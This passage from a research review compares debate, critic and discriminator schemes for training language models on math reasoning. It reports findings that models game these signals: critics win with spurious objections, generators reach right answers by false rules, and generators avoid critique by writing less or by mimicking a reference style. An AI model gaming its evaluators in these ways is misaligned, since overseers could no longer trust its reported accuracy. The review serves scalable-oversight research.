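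According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on MATH, which the model could already mostly solve. Wells and colleagues also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues used a model with much more room to improve, and they restricted the critiques rather than the hidden reasoning.

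Easy problems probably encourage spurious criticism. If 95% of answers are right and the judge believes only true objections, the critic can win at most 5% of the time unless it misleads the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak, so the critic could win more often by finding real errors. Limiting the critic's reasoning makes real errors harder to find, whereas limiting its word count makes it harder to overwhelm the judge. Since the DeepMind critic also came to dominate without word limits, I suspect that word limits explain much of the difference between the studies, but the studies also used different models and judges.

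*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that cooperating debaters can sometimes teach a learner better than competing ones, and that small errors in the verifier's feedback can do disproportionate harm.

### Right answers rather than sound arguments

The judge in the DeepMind experiment is instructed to favor the generator if its final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning, unless the solution relies on an advanced result without proving it.

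A critic that correctly objects to the false rule would therefore probably lose if the answer is 40, as with the verifier agent in MarsRL. The measurements wouldn't reveal this either, because accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth depend only on final answers.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could reach right answers through flawed reasoning, and that their rule makes the judge's task harder. After finding a flaw, the judge can no longer rely on the answer and may have to solve the whole problem. This loses much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one step. The experiment is good evidence that criticism can protect a reward for right answers, but it doesn't test whether criticism makes the arguments sounder.

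Presenting the argument in small steps wasn't enough by itself. In runs without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster when the generator wrote short numbered steps for the judge to check than when it wrote ordinary solutions.

### Rulings on individual steps

Other experiments do have a model judge parts of an argument. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) divide a solution into slices of up to about 320 tokens. A second model, the discriminator, marks each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward is 1 for a right answer plus the share of slices marked sound.

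In one problem, the reasoner had to find which whole numbers are a difference of two positive squares. It claimed that every multiple of 4 works, and the discriminator rejected that slice. The claim fails for 4, which can only be written as 2² − 0², and 0 isn't positive.

The discriminator trains alongside the reasoner. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME for a seven-billion-parameter reasoner.

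| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% |
| Right answers and an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7% |
| Right answers and a fixed discriminator | 58.6% |
| Right answers and a discriminator that keeps learning | 61.3% |

These results are good evidence that rewarding slices can raise accuracy, and that it helps if the discriminator keeps learning. They are weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the discriminator is rewarded for telling the reasoner's slices from reference slices and for giving verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was right. It too could therefore learn to approve the false rule.

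The reward for telling slices apart can also favor style, because a reasoner can score well with this kind of opponent partly by sounding like the reference. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reasoner to resemble Gemini's reasoning. Human experts told the two apart 82.3% of the time before training but only 55.9% after, and guessing would give 50%.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a sneaky generator against a critic one step at a time. The generator rewrites a correct step to include an error, and the critic must detect it. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. To confirm the error, another model continues the solution several times from each version of the step. The rewritten step is used only if at least 75% of continuations from the original succeed and none from the rewritten one do.

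After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels for errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The critic can help a solver by rejecting bad steps while the solver works, but the game doesn't train the solver. The game also keeps only errors that make the result wrong, so the critic gets no practice at finding a false rule that still leads to the correct answer, 40.

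The approach closest to Irving and colleagues' idea of narrowing a dispute hasn't worked yet. In Guan and Hou's experiments (*When Debate Fails*, 2026), a prover splits a claim about a long text into smaller claims. An estimator gives the probability that each is true, and the prover picks one where it predicts the estimator's error is largest. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a stronger model to judge. The estimator's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so an answer of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25.

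With a one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In an example from a larger model, its estimates stayed close to 0.5, and the smaller claims the prover produced had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale. That conclusion seems premature, because they used models with at most eight billion parameters and the prover barely changed during training. The method can't be tested well with a prover that doesn't split claims sensibly.

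### Checking the objection

An outside check can prevent a critic from being rewarded for spurious objections. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic must name one specific fault, and a separate validator checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. Bold text and confident language don't help the critic, because it no longer has to persuade a judge.

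The experiments covered short biographies, which were checked against Wikipedia, and computer programs, for which the critic proposed test cases. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct with *RLAC*, compared with 86.7% with a method that checked every fact. *RLAC* needed about 77,000 checks and the other method 439,000.

The critic had to keep learning here too. In a test with a smaller model, freezing the critic raised the share of correct facts slightly, from 81.7% to 82.5%, but reduced the average number of correct facts per biography from 21.6 to 17.8. The generator had learned to avoid objections partly by writing less. A reliable validator was just as important. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

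A game like the one in *RLAC* could catch the planner's false rule even when the team answers 40, though *RLAC* doesn't test mathematical arguments. The critic could propose the earlier counterexample, with 4 and 6 as the divisors, and a program could confirm that the rule gives the wrong count. The critic would look for problems that expose the rule, so the trainer wouldn't have to guess them in advance. This would work only for claims general enough to try on other cases, and someone would still have to check that the critic had stated the planner's rule fairly.
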